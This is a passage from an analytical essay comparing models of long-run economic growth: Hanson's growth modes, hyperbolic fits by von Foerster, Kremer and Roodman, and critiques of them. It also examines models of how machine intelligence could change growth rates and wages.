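| Growth added to output | CES | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the mode itself | CES | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

The ten dates cover two centuries, and three of them had already passed when Hanson published them. By the measure that gave the dates 1976 and 1996, the industrial mode had lasted longer than either earlier mode before its official start date.

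The transition would be quick. In a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson supposed that the world economy grows 6 percent a year in 2039 and 2040, and that a new mode then arrives as gradually as industry did. Growth would still be within normal variation in 2041, then reach 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. Someone who waited for clear evidence would have only a few years to prepare.

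Finney (2004), who reposted the essay, asked how it fit with Hanson's earlier argument that no single technology was likely to push the economy into very fast growth. The essay gives at least part of an answer. Land and energy take only a small fraction of the world's spending, so even a large improvement in either would do little, but human labour receives about 70 percent of world income. Machines that could do almost everything people do, such as brain emulations, would remove that cost, and people could build them as fast as the economy needed them. This argument is about machines and labour, and the growth record supports it only by showing that large accelerations have happened before.

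### How much three transitions can support

The three CES speed-ups are similar, but three cases are weak evidence about the size of a fourth. If speed-ups, measured as powers of 2, follow a bell curve, the standard 95 percent range for the next one is about 48 to 650 times, which means a doubling time between half a week and seven weeks. Without the brain data, only two speed-ups remain, and the range runs from no acceleration to about 39,000 times. Nearly all of the forecast's apparent precision therefore depends on treating half a billion years of animal brain growth as the same kind of thing as economic growth. Hanson concedes that brain size does not translate directly into output.

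The regularity also depends on a few prehistoric data points. The version Finney discussed in March 2000 still used Deevey's figures, and its CES model had two modes before farming, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. The speed-up between them was only about elevenfold. If the next transition resembled that one, the economy would double about every seven months. Hanson's revision of April 2000 used the newer population estimates and added brain growth as the earliest mode. The genetic evidence was a good reason to change the data, but replacing three points with two was enough to remove the elevenfold speed-up, the only one that did not fit.

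The main forecast also changed. In a short June message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In March 2000 he announced the revised paper under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* and wrote that he was basically predicting a singularity.

| Version | Arrival of the next mode | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | within about 50 years | one month to four years |
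| March 2000 | within a century | weeks |
| May 2000 | within a century | perhaps as short as two weeks |
| December 2000 | within a century | days |
| 2004 essay | within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |

As the doubling time got shorter, Hanson's wording became more cautious. In May 2000 he found it hard to escape the conclusion that the world would likely see such a change within a century. In the abstract of his final version, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear, which is closer to what the evidence supports. Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar judgment in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. He sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but thinks Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess if they do.

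### Testing the model on the twentieth century

Hanson checked his models by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900 and predicting the next hundred years. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in output, and output actually grew 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth. Its final doubling time of 6.4 years was almost exactly right, but it put industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than those of growth rates.

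A prediction of 35 against 37 over a century is impressive, but it does not test the forecast of a new mode, because by 1900 the Industrial Revolution was more than a century old and its faster growth was already in the data. Predicting industry from the modes before it would be harder. By Hanson's rule, farming should have lasted as many doublings as hunting, about 8.9, which would have put the start of industry around the year 3200, more than a thousand years too late. The two earlier speed-ups would have correctly implied a large acceleration, with an industrial doubling time of 4 to 6 years. That is close to the CES estimate of 6.3, but in De Long's series the world economy has never doubled in less than about 12 years.

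Growth since 2000 also tests the model. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the world economy grew 3.5 percent in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 percent for 2026. At those rates output doubles every 20 to 23 years. The forecast of a new mode could still prove right, since even the June 1998 version allowed until about 2048. But the CES model also implies a growth rate for each year before a new mode arrives, which can be calculated from Hanson's published parameters.

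| Period | Yearly growth in the CES model | Recorded yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| 1990s | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| 2026 | 5.9% | 3.1% (forecast) |

The first two recorded figures come from De Long's series and include his adjustment for new goods, which the last two lack. In the 1990s that adjustment added about 0.7 percentage points a year, far too little to close the gap in 2025. Growth in the model also keeps rising as industry gains weight, while recorded growth has fallen since the 1960s. That decline was already visible in the data Hanson fitted. A model covering two million years can be broadly right even if it is wrong for sixty of them, and Hanson's fits also miss fluctuations that last 500 to 1,500 years. But the forecast of a doubling time in weeks starts from the 6.3-year figure, and so far the economy has been moving away from it. If the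 industrial mode doubles every 15 to 20 years instead, the same three speed-ups would give a next doubling time of roughly three to seven weeks.

### Testing it on prehistory

Hanson later proposed tests of his own in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He says the model predicts that within a century or so, the economy will shift, in five years or less, to a mode where it doubles every month or faster. One reader objected that this was not much of a prediction, since most people who remembered it would be dead by then.

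The model can also be tested against archaeology. Many researchers had described a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, comparable in importance to farming or industry. If that was a separate growth mode, Hanson's list is wrong, because his model requires one long hunting era with fairly smooth growth. He also expects the change to farming to have been about as smooth as the change to industry, with growth speeding up gradually from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed about 5,000 years ago. He compares this to the acceleration between 1600 and 1900. The two transitions are similar in length relative to the previous mode's doubling time, at roughly 40 and 33 percent of it.

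Hanson cites a report in the journal *Science* as support. The anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had argued in 2000 that modern behaviour developed in Africa over some 300,000 years. Newer finds supported their argument. Hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan was full of objects typical of much later sites.

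These finds count against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, although spear points do not show how fast the population or its output was growing. The finds fit Hanson's description of his equations better than they fit the equations themselves. A transition power of 2.4 makes the change to farming sharp. With the published parameters, the growth rate in 10,000 BC was still only about 2 percent above the hunters' rate, which leaves almost no room for tens of thousands of years of gradual acceleration. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that the agricultural revolution took a few millennia. If growth sped up slowly from 100,000 years ago, the farming transition was much more gradual than his best fit implies.

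## Did growth jump between modes, or accelerate along one curve?

A very gradual change to farming would fit a different reading of history, in which there are no separate modes and growth has been hyperbolic, speeding up as the world economy gets larger. This idea is older than Hanson's and was first applied to population.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Animals in a confined space usually multiply more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might do the opposite, because they can communicate and work together against nature. Their best fit was:

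population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The bracket reaches zero late in 2026, and they named Friday, 13 November, as the day population would become infinite. The fit was serious, though they were presumably joking about the day, as Kremer (1993) remarks in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
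| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. For about three decades, population ran slightly ahead of the formula. Umpleby's 1987 paper was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the date. According to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, population left the curve around 2000, and the formula failed because it has no limit on resources. But the population growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, as Roodman mentions in an article for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Kremer had a better explanation for both the decline and the curve itself.

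### More people, more ideas

Kremer combined two old ideas. The first is that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. With A for technology, p for population and g for the inventiveness of each person:

growth rate of A = g × p

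The second idea, which Ricardo also relied on, comes from Thomas Malthus: population grows until land is scarce and people have just enough to live on. Technology therefore determines how many people can live. If c is the share of output that goes to land, population is proportional to A^(1/c). Kremer's generous estimate of c is one third, in which case 1 percent better technology feeds about 3 percent more people. Combining the two gives:

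growth rate of p = (g/c) × p

This is the hyperbolic equation with an exponent B of 1. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, the percentage gains shrink as technology improves, but population growth is still proportional to population to the power of two thirds.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with annual growth 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. Population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when he gave longer periods more weight. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08, although estimates from other versions of the test ranged from 0.91 to 1.43.

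His second test relies much less on ancient population figures. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and fire-making, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The chance that a random ranking of the five regions would match their order of size is 1 in 120.

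The order supports Kremer, but the quantities do not fit well. For the model to reach the Old World's population density in 1500, each billion people would have to add about 3.4 percentage points to yearly growth, more than six times his regression estimate. With that value, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, but the actual figure was about 0.36. Kremer suggests that differences in land quality or errors in the starting population may partly explain the mismatch, and concedes that the simplicity of the equations may too.

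He also did not expect growth to reach infinity. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than that, income per person starts to rise. As people get richer, they eventually have fewer children, and population growth falls. His regression line would have implied population growth of about 4 percent a year in 2019, but the actual rate was about 1 percent.

### Roodman's many histories

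Roodman applied the hyperbolic equation to gross world product and added chance. In his model, output Y changes over a short time by:

(s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × time + a random shock

The first term represents growth from reinvested output. The second, with a negative δ, covers losses through wear, death and forgetting. The shocks stand for events such as plagues or early inventions, and each one affects all later growth, so the model gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. For example, a society that invents the wheel a thousand years sooner reaches every later stage sooner.

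His main data series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. The best fit gives the B of 0.55 used in the earlier example, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the simulations that start from 2019 output, output reaches infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The probability of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69.

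That last number assumes that the equation is right, which is much less certain. Roodman's other fits show how far the results depend on what goes in:

- With data from one million BCE, the median date is 2060 if he uses yearly figures after 1950 and 2041 if he uses one figure per decade. In the 2060 version, humanity had a 97.8 percent chance of never taking off at all.
- Raising or lowering all the figures, by amounts that reflect how uncertain each one is, moves the date only to 2043 or 2050.
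- With population instead of output, the median date is 2175.
- With output per person, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

The model describes total output since 10,000 BCE quite well. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

### Why infinity may mean instability

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047. His equation leaves out physical limits. It also leaves out how long inventions take to spread and how people change what they invest in, and he thinks either could start to matter as growth speeds up.

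He takes seriously the tendency behind the infinity. His Open Philanthropy article imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills raises output to 2, and doubling technology raises it to 4. If reinvestment rises in proportion to output, each input gains 4 units in the next generation, reaching 6, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. The Solow model avoids this acceleration because it takes the growth of technology and labour as given.

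When output affects every input, growth is unstable in both directions. Roodman simulated two economies that were identical except that one began with 0.03117 units of technology, capital and skill and the other with 0.03107. The first stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800, while the second never escaped poverty. In another simulation, growth used up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or break down.

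Roodman's main criticism of Hanson also concerns causes. He argues that a sum of exponentials implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago and just took different times to become visible. Growth then depends on the date, and nothing explains how the state of the economy at one time leads to its state at the next. Hanson suggested causes, such as networks of specialists, but did not put them into his equations. Kremer's equations include a cause, although that does not make them a better description of what happened.

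Roodman also notes that Hanson's pattern leads to a singularity of its own if it continues. If each mode lasts eight doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before, a mode that doubled every two weeks would last 16 weeks and the next about 18 hours. All the modes after that would together last about seven minutes.

### Can the early data distinguish steps from a curve?

The strongest challenge to the hyperbolic reading concerns the data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that growth before the Industrial Revolution followed a hyperbola. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He argues that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. When he fitted the growth equation to population figures that stop in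 1700, the exponent was between −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero, which is within that range, would mean ordinary exponential growth.

In Kremer's data, the apparent acceleration of growth during the farming era depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. With his estimate of 170 million people, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.073 percent a year from then to 1600, so the growth rate seems to have doubled. With 255 million people, 50 percent more, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.047 percent and the acceleration almost disappears. Roodman uses an uncertainty of 75 percent for that date.

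In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to rely on. But he still thought the hyperbola was the better model, because it needs fewer parameters than a series of exponentials and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answered that a change from farming to industry lasting several centuries would produce much the same acceleration, so the later data cannot be used to choose between the two models.

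Roodman's answer was partly about what to test, since Kremer's exponent of 1 may well be wrong, but any exponent above zero eventually leads to infinity. He also wanted critics to say how large and how random a model's errors may be, because otherwise almost any curve can be said to fit. He had applied this standard to his own model by fitting it only to data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. In similar tests, the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Three such results in a row are hard to dismiss as luck, and they favour a jump, at least for the Industrial Revolution. Roodman grants that accelerations may be best seen as episodes.

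Further curve-fitting is unlikely to settle the rest. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it uses De Long's series, which is mostly based on population. Population historians have long copied and adjusted one another's estimates, so a similar result from another series is not independent confirmation. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous, which seems fair.

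### The slowdown and falling fertility

Recent data are much better, and they fit the hyperbola poorly. Since 1960, output has fallen further and further below what Roodman's model predicts. A smooth curve with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of 6.5 percent in 2019 and 8.7 percent in 2026. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026. Restarting the curve from that rate moves the date of infinite output to about 2085.

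Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and that this one may be a pause of a century or so. That is possible, but a theory that allows century-long pauses is of little use for predicting growth over the next few decades.

Falling fertility is a more serious problem because it breaks a link in the feedback. More output used to mean more people, but as the world got richer, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–2020. In Roodman's multi-factor model, the number φ represents how existing technology affects the returns to research. He derives a value of about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015, which means that doubling technology cuts what a given research budget yields to an eighth. With his illustrative figures, growth can still explode for any φ above −9, because a larger economy supports more people, capital and schooling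 as well as more research. But if population stops responding to output and his other figures stay the same, growth can explode only if φ is above about −1.6, so an economy with a φ of −3 would settle into steady growth. Machines that could do people's work might restore the link, since a growing economy could build more of them.

### Productivity that grows by equal amounts

Growth may not even be exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares a model in which total factor productivity rises by a fairly stable percentage each year with one in which it rises by a fairly stable amount. The Jones cited here is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.

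If American productivity is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5 percent growth at first, half that once productivity had doubled, and about 1 percent after 60 years. When the three economists fitted additive and exponential models to 1947–1983 and projected them to 2019, the additive model predicted the slowdown and the exponential one greatly overshot. Even someone who strongly favoured the exponential model in 1890, and considered only these two, should have been almost certain of the additive one by 2022. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they studied, where the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger.

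They don't claim productivity follows an exactly straight line, and a model with a slight upward curve could fit as well. Output per worker also grows faster than total factor productivity, as in the Solow model.

Kremer's theory could be consistent with additive growth if each person added a fixed amount to technology each year, because a larger population would then add more. But world population has quadrupled since 1930, while the yearly gain in American productivity has stayed about the same. This is strong evidence against the idea that more people reliably bring faster progress in the modern period.

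The yearly gain has changed, though. With productivity in 1890 set to 1, the gain was about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. Jones and colleagues find that it also rises during industrial revolutions. This looks more like Hanson's steps than a hyperbola, except that percentage growth slows between the steps.

### What to expect, and what could settle it

The readings imply quite different growth rates by the middle of the century.

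| Reading | Growth around 2050 |
|---|---|
| Hyperbola, restarted from 3.1 percent in 2026 | 5.2 percent a year and rising |
| Hanson's modes | ordinary growth, unless a new mode has begun and output doubles within weeks |
| One transition, already over | 2.5 percent a year or less, the conventional forecast as Roodman describes it |
| Equal additions to productivity | American productivity growth of 0.7 percent a year, down from 0.8 percent in 2026 |

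It will take a long time to tell from world output whether growth jumps between modes or accelerates along one curve. On the restarted hyperbola, growth would be only 3.7 percent in 2036, which an ordinary boom could match. Hanson's next mode would be obvious within a few years of starting, but its absence until then would be only weak evidence against it.

Archaeology might help sooner. A roughly constant average rate of population growth from early farming until about 1500 would support separate modes, while a rate that kept rising would support the single curve. Garfinkel draws on several studies that estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains at different times. They show populations surging at different dates in different regions, which he connects with the start of intensive farming. Christiano doubts the method because people who change how they live also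 leave different things behind. Separate records from Eurasia and the Americas before 1500 would be a good independent test, but Roodman considers the American series too short and uncertain.

A new step could show up in productivity statistics as a lasting rise in the yearly gain, but detecting it would take years. Although the gain began to rise in the 1930s, an estimate using only the data available at the time would not have reached the new level until about 1950.

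## What happens to growth and wages when machines can do human jobs?

Hanson's candidate for the cause of a new step in growth was a machine that could do people's jobs. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998) models an economy with such machines. Hanson announced the model in September 1998, the month he drafted his paper on growth modes. He found that growth could easily become ten times as fast, while wages could fall as quickly as computer prices. He revised the paper in 2001 as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, and economists who review the subject still use simplified versions of his model.

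### Computers that help and machines that replace

Hanson starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function with three inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital (including education), and A is the general level of technology. Labour, L, is human labour, H, plus the labour of machines intelligent enough to take a person's place, U. More ordinary computers raise wages by making people more productive, whereas more machine workers add to the supply of labour, as more people would.

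Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only 71 percent. That would happen if production also needed an input in fixed supply, such as land. He assumes that the human population grows 1.5 percent a year, that general technology improves 1 percent a year, and that computer prices halve every two years.

The falling price helps to explain why nobody builds machine workers at first. Whoever buys a computer has to cover both the interest on the money and the computer's loss of value. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. At 5 percent interest, a machine worker that costs $1 million must bring in about $400,000 a year. If a person will do the same work for $50,000 a year, no investor wants the machine. Six years later the machine costs $125,000 and needs to bring in only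 about $50,000 a year, so investors start to buy.

From then on, people and machines do the same work for the same pay. If wages were higher than the yearly cost of a machine, investors would buy more machines until the two were equal. Wages therefore fall with computer prices, to $25,000 after two more years and $12,500 after four. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to live on.

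Machine intelligence has no date of invention in this model, since people may know how to build such machines long before it is profitable to do so. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, credit Hanson with the point that rising wages would eventually make the machines profitable even if their price never fell. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

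### From 4.3 to 45 percent a year

When growth is steady, Hanson's model reduces to one equation:

growth = (a + h × n + m × c) / (1 − β − m)

Here a is the growth of general technology, n is population growth and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. h is the exponent on human work, and m is the exponent on work done by computers of any kind. When machines start to replace people, labour's 0.25 moves from h to m.

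| | Before machine workers | With machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| h and m | 0.25 and 0.02 | 0 and 0.27 |
| Top of the fraction | 2.07% | 10.4% |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The numerator grows fivefold because an input that gets cheaper by 35 percent a year has replaced one that grows by 1.5 percent. The denominator halves because people can now use extra output to make extra workers, which they could not do when all workers were human. The 45 percent is a continuous rate, so output would rise by 57 percent over a full year.

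The result is sensitive to the fraction's denominator. When Hanson raises all three exponents by a fifth, and slows general technology to keep the starting rate the same, the new doubling time falls below six months. His original exponents leave 0.23 for land and other fixed resources, which is probably too much, since Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. Setting β to 0.68 leaves only 0.05, and the same calculation then gives a doubling time of about four months.

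Hanson expected readers to find such growth unbelievable. To defend it, he cited his own growth-mode forecast, which at the time gave a median date of about 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. That has not happened, so the forecast no longer supports his case, although the model does not depend on a date.

### Jobs that only people can do

Some customers may always want a human to serve them, perhaps for the status. If such work keeps an exponent of 0.05, growth is 31 percent a year instead of 45, and the economy doubles in 27 months.

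This small change reverses the long-run result for wages. People who do human-only work earn a fixed share of output, so their wages rise as fast as output per person, almost 30 percent a year. But their wages start from a much lower base, because the share has dropped from 0.25 to 0.05. Output per person must grow fivefold to make up for that, which takes between five and six years at the new rate.

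### Technology that improves with experience

So far, technology improves at the same pace however fast the economy grows. Hanson also tries learning by doing, in which general technology improves with everything people have ever produced, and computers get cheaper with every computer they have ever made. He sets the strength of the two effects, φ and ψ, at 0.23 and 0.89 so that the economy again starts with a doubling time of 16 years. The bottom of the fraction becomes:

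1 − β − φ − m / (1 − ψ)

Dividing by 1 − 0.89 multiplies m by about nine, so computers need to take over only a little human work to use up what remains.

| Exponent on human work | Bottom of the fraction | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.088 | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.006 | 13 months |
| 0.24 | below zero | growth accelerates without end |

With technology improving at a fixed pace, the change from 0.25 to 0.241 would only shorten the doubling time to 14 years. (Hanson's printed formula ties computer prices to the growth of output, but his numbers fit only if he ties them to the growth in the number of computers.)

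The dramatic result depends heavily on the starting values. Hanson attributes the whole fall in computer prices to experience in making computers, which puts the economy very close to the threshold of explosive growth before any automation. He left learning by doing out of his main results to keep them conservative.

### Replacing people one job at a time

Hanson's second model has a continuous range of jobs, because a sudden switch from human to machine labour is unrealistic. He ranks the jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where the human advantage is small, people do the rest, and computers take over more jobs as they get cheaper. The jobs complement one another, as designing, building and marketing a product do.

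If computers do a fraction b of the jobs, wages are proportional to (1 − b) × output per person. When b goes from 10 to 20 percent, people keep eight ninths of their jobs, so wages rise if output per person grows by more than 12.5 percent in the meantime. People lose half of their remaining jobs when b goes from 90 to 95 percent, so output per person must double to keep wages level. Computers can therefore raise wages for generations and later lower them, even if the way computers work doesn't change.

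The change could be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22 percent a year, computers go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years, and wages fall by a quarter. If output per person grows at an ordinary 2 percent, the change still takes only about six years. The factor of three matters much more, and Hanson has no data for it. If it were 30, the change would take about 12 years.

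In a third model, Hanson separates hardware from software and raw human labour from training. Only hardware gets cheaper quickly, so jobs that need a lot of software or training are harder to automate. The effects on growth and wages remain much the same.

### How the assumptions hold up

The fall in computer prices contributes most to the result. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. At 8 percent, Hanson's equation gives growth of about 13 percent a year with machine workers, up from 3 percent. More recent gains in AI have been much faster. Between 2014 and 2023, better hardware made the computing behind language models 45 times as efficient, about twice the improvement that Hanson's assumption implies, and better algorithms multiplied that efficiency by another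 22,000.

Hanson also assumes that people can build any amount of capital instantly. With the discount rate of 3 percent and the risk aversion of 1 from his other 1998 model, investors in an economy growing at 45 percent would demand interest of about 47 percent. People would have to invest about three quarters of what they produced, compared with two fifths before. The model also assumes that capital never wears out. Wear would not change the growth rate, because it only adds a constant percentage to the yearly cost of capital, but people would have to invest even more.

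*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030 and assumes that capital takes time to adjust, so its owners receive much of the gain from automation while it is scarce. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15 percent a year, and the labour share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in all other jobs end up 34 percent higher, because AI in this model does no physical work and those jobs complement the work it does.

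Hanson did not consider new kinds of jobs, which have often absorbed displaced workers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Someone who writes instructions for an AI system, for example, has to define a goal, write, read, and judge the result. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task people can do, so it could do new jobs as soon as they appeared. New jobs could therefore delay Hanson's result, but they could not prevent it once machines had matched all human abilities.

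Finally, only cost limits the number of machine workers. In Hanson's main example, their number grows at 80 percent a year, doubling about every ten months. The computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips happens to have grown at the same rate over the past six years. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the stock of these chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. They assume that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Other common estimates are 10 to 1,000 times higher, which would reduce the number of virtual researchers to between 10,000 and a million. On any of these estimates, machine workers would start as a tiny addition to a human workforce of more than three billion.

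### Do wages have to fall?

Almost every model of full automation predicts much higher output and a much smaller share of it for workers. Wages depend on which change is larger. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) examines the common argument that wages must fall because nobody will pay a person well if a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The price of electricity might instead rise towards the wage, because a kilowatt-hour that can do a day's work is very valuable and power companies can charge accordingly.

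The common argument usually holds for a single occupation, because adding many robot translators would lower the value of translation. Whether it holds for the whole economy depends on what happens when all labour and capital double. Trammell's results apply when effective capital is abundant and technology does not favour any one use of it.

| If labour and capital double, output | Machines replace people almost completely | Machines replace people perfectly |
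|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | wages may rise or fall | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | wages may rise or fall |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Hanson's model belongs in the top right. Nordhaus reaches the opposite conclusion about wages largely because the machines in his model never replace people perfectly. If doubling all inputs exactly doubles output and machines are perfect replacements, robots are like immigrants with the same skills as everyone else. Wages can return to where they were once people have built enough tools and buildings for the larger workforce.

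Fixed resources push wages down as more workers have to share them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, relies on this effect to argue that wages could plausibly fall below subsistence. How soon the effect would matter is less clear, because natural resources earn a small share of income today and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

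A bigger threat to wages in Hanson's model is that machine workers get cheaper much faster than everything else improves. Investors then move money away from tools that help people and into machines that replace them. In one model by Trammell and Korinek, wages fall if general technology improves more slowly than the growth rate of robot productivity multiplied by the exponent on equipment. With robots improving 35 percent a year and an exponent of one third, general technology would have to improve by almost 12 percent a year to keep wages level, and Hanson assumes 1 percent. In another of their models, technology improves equipment but not robots, and wages stay level even though land is fixed.

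In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that workers as a group end up better off. Once machines can do every essential task, a worker's wage equals the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If that takes ten units of computing power and each unit produces $5,000 of output a year, the wage is $50,000. In this model, doubling both computing power and labour doubles output, so a unit of computing power keeps its value however much people build. The amount needed to replace a worker also eventually stops falling. Wages therefore level off at a positive value while output keeps growing, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

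Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before automation. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so if they earned less than that outside the zone, the market would not be using their labour efficiently. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or minerals, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Even without that problem, individual workers can lose while the total rises. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, so today's workers, who already benefit from partial automation, could still end up worse off.

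Korinek and Suh find that wages rise for a long time and then collapse. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by around 85 percent by the time machines do 91 percent. The initial rise is fairly robust, because automation first makes the remaining human work more valuable. The wage level after full automation is much less certain. Trammell points out that it depends on which parameter the economist holds fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for labour, and that another equally reasonable choice could give almost any level. Korinek agreed that he and Suh had no particular justification for their choice.

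### Who owns the machines

Hanson adds that even as wages fall, income per person could rise rapidly if people kept a constant fraction of all capital, including the machine workers or the debts those machines owed. For example, a household might earn $60,000 in wages and $2,000 from investments when machines start to replace people. With Hanson's main numbers, its wages would then halve every two years while its investment income grew as fast as the economy.

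| Years | Wages | Investment income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $2,000 | $62,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $4,900 | $34,900 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $12,100 | $27,100 |
| 6 | $7,500 | $29,800 | $37,300 |
| 8 | $3,750 | $73,400 | $77,100 |
| 10 | $1,900 | $180,600 | $182,500 |

A household without investments would have only the wages. The household in the table eventually gets rich, but first its income falls by more than half in four years. To keep its fraction of capital, it must reinvest as much of its income as other owners do, so it can't spend everything in the last column. If it sells its investments to get through the bad years, it loses most of the later gain.

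In *Response to Robin Hanson* (2009), the software executive Martin Ford objected that the economy could not grow while wages collapsed, because workers are also customers. Firms that expected no customers would not invest, and their shares would not make anybody rich. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that any income workers lose goes to the owners of capital. Firms could produce what those owners wanted, so growth could continue even if the result was unjust. Ford then described businesses cutting jobs, homeowners defaulting on mortgages and demand falling further. Hanson accepted that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive but denied that production had to fall.

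Hanson is right about the accounting, and growth theory does not require most buyers to be workers. But his model assumes that people consume or invest everything the economy produces. This rules out a slump in demand, so the model cannot be used to test Ford's worry about the transition. The much newer model by Korinek and colleagues also leaves out how job losses can reduce spending and cause more job losses.

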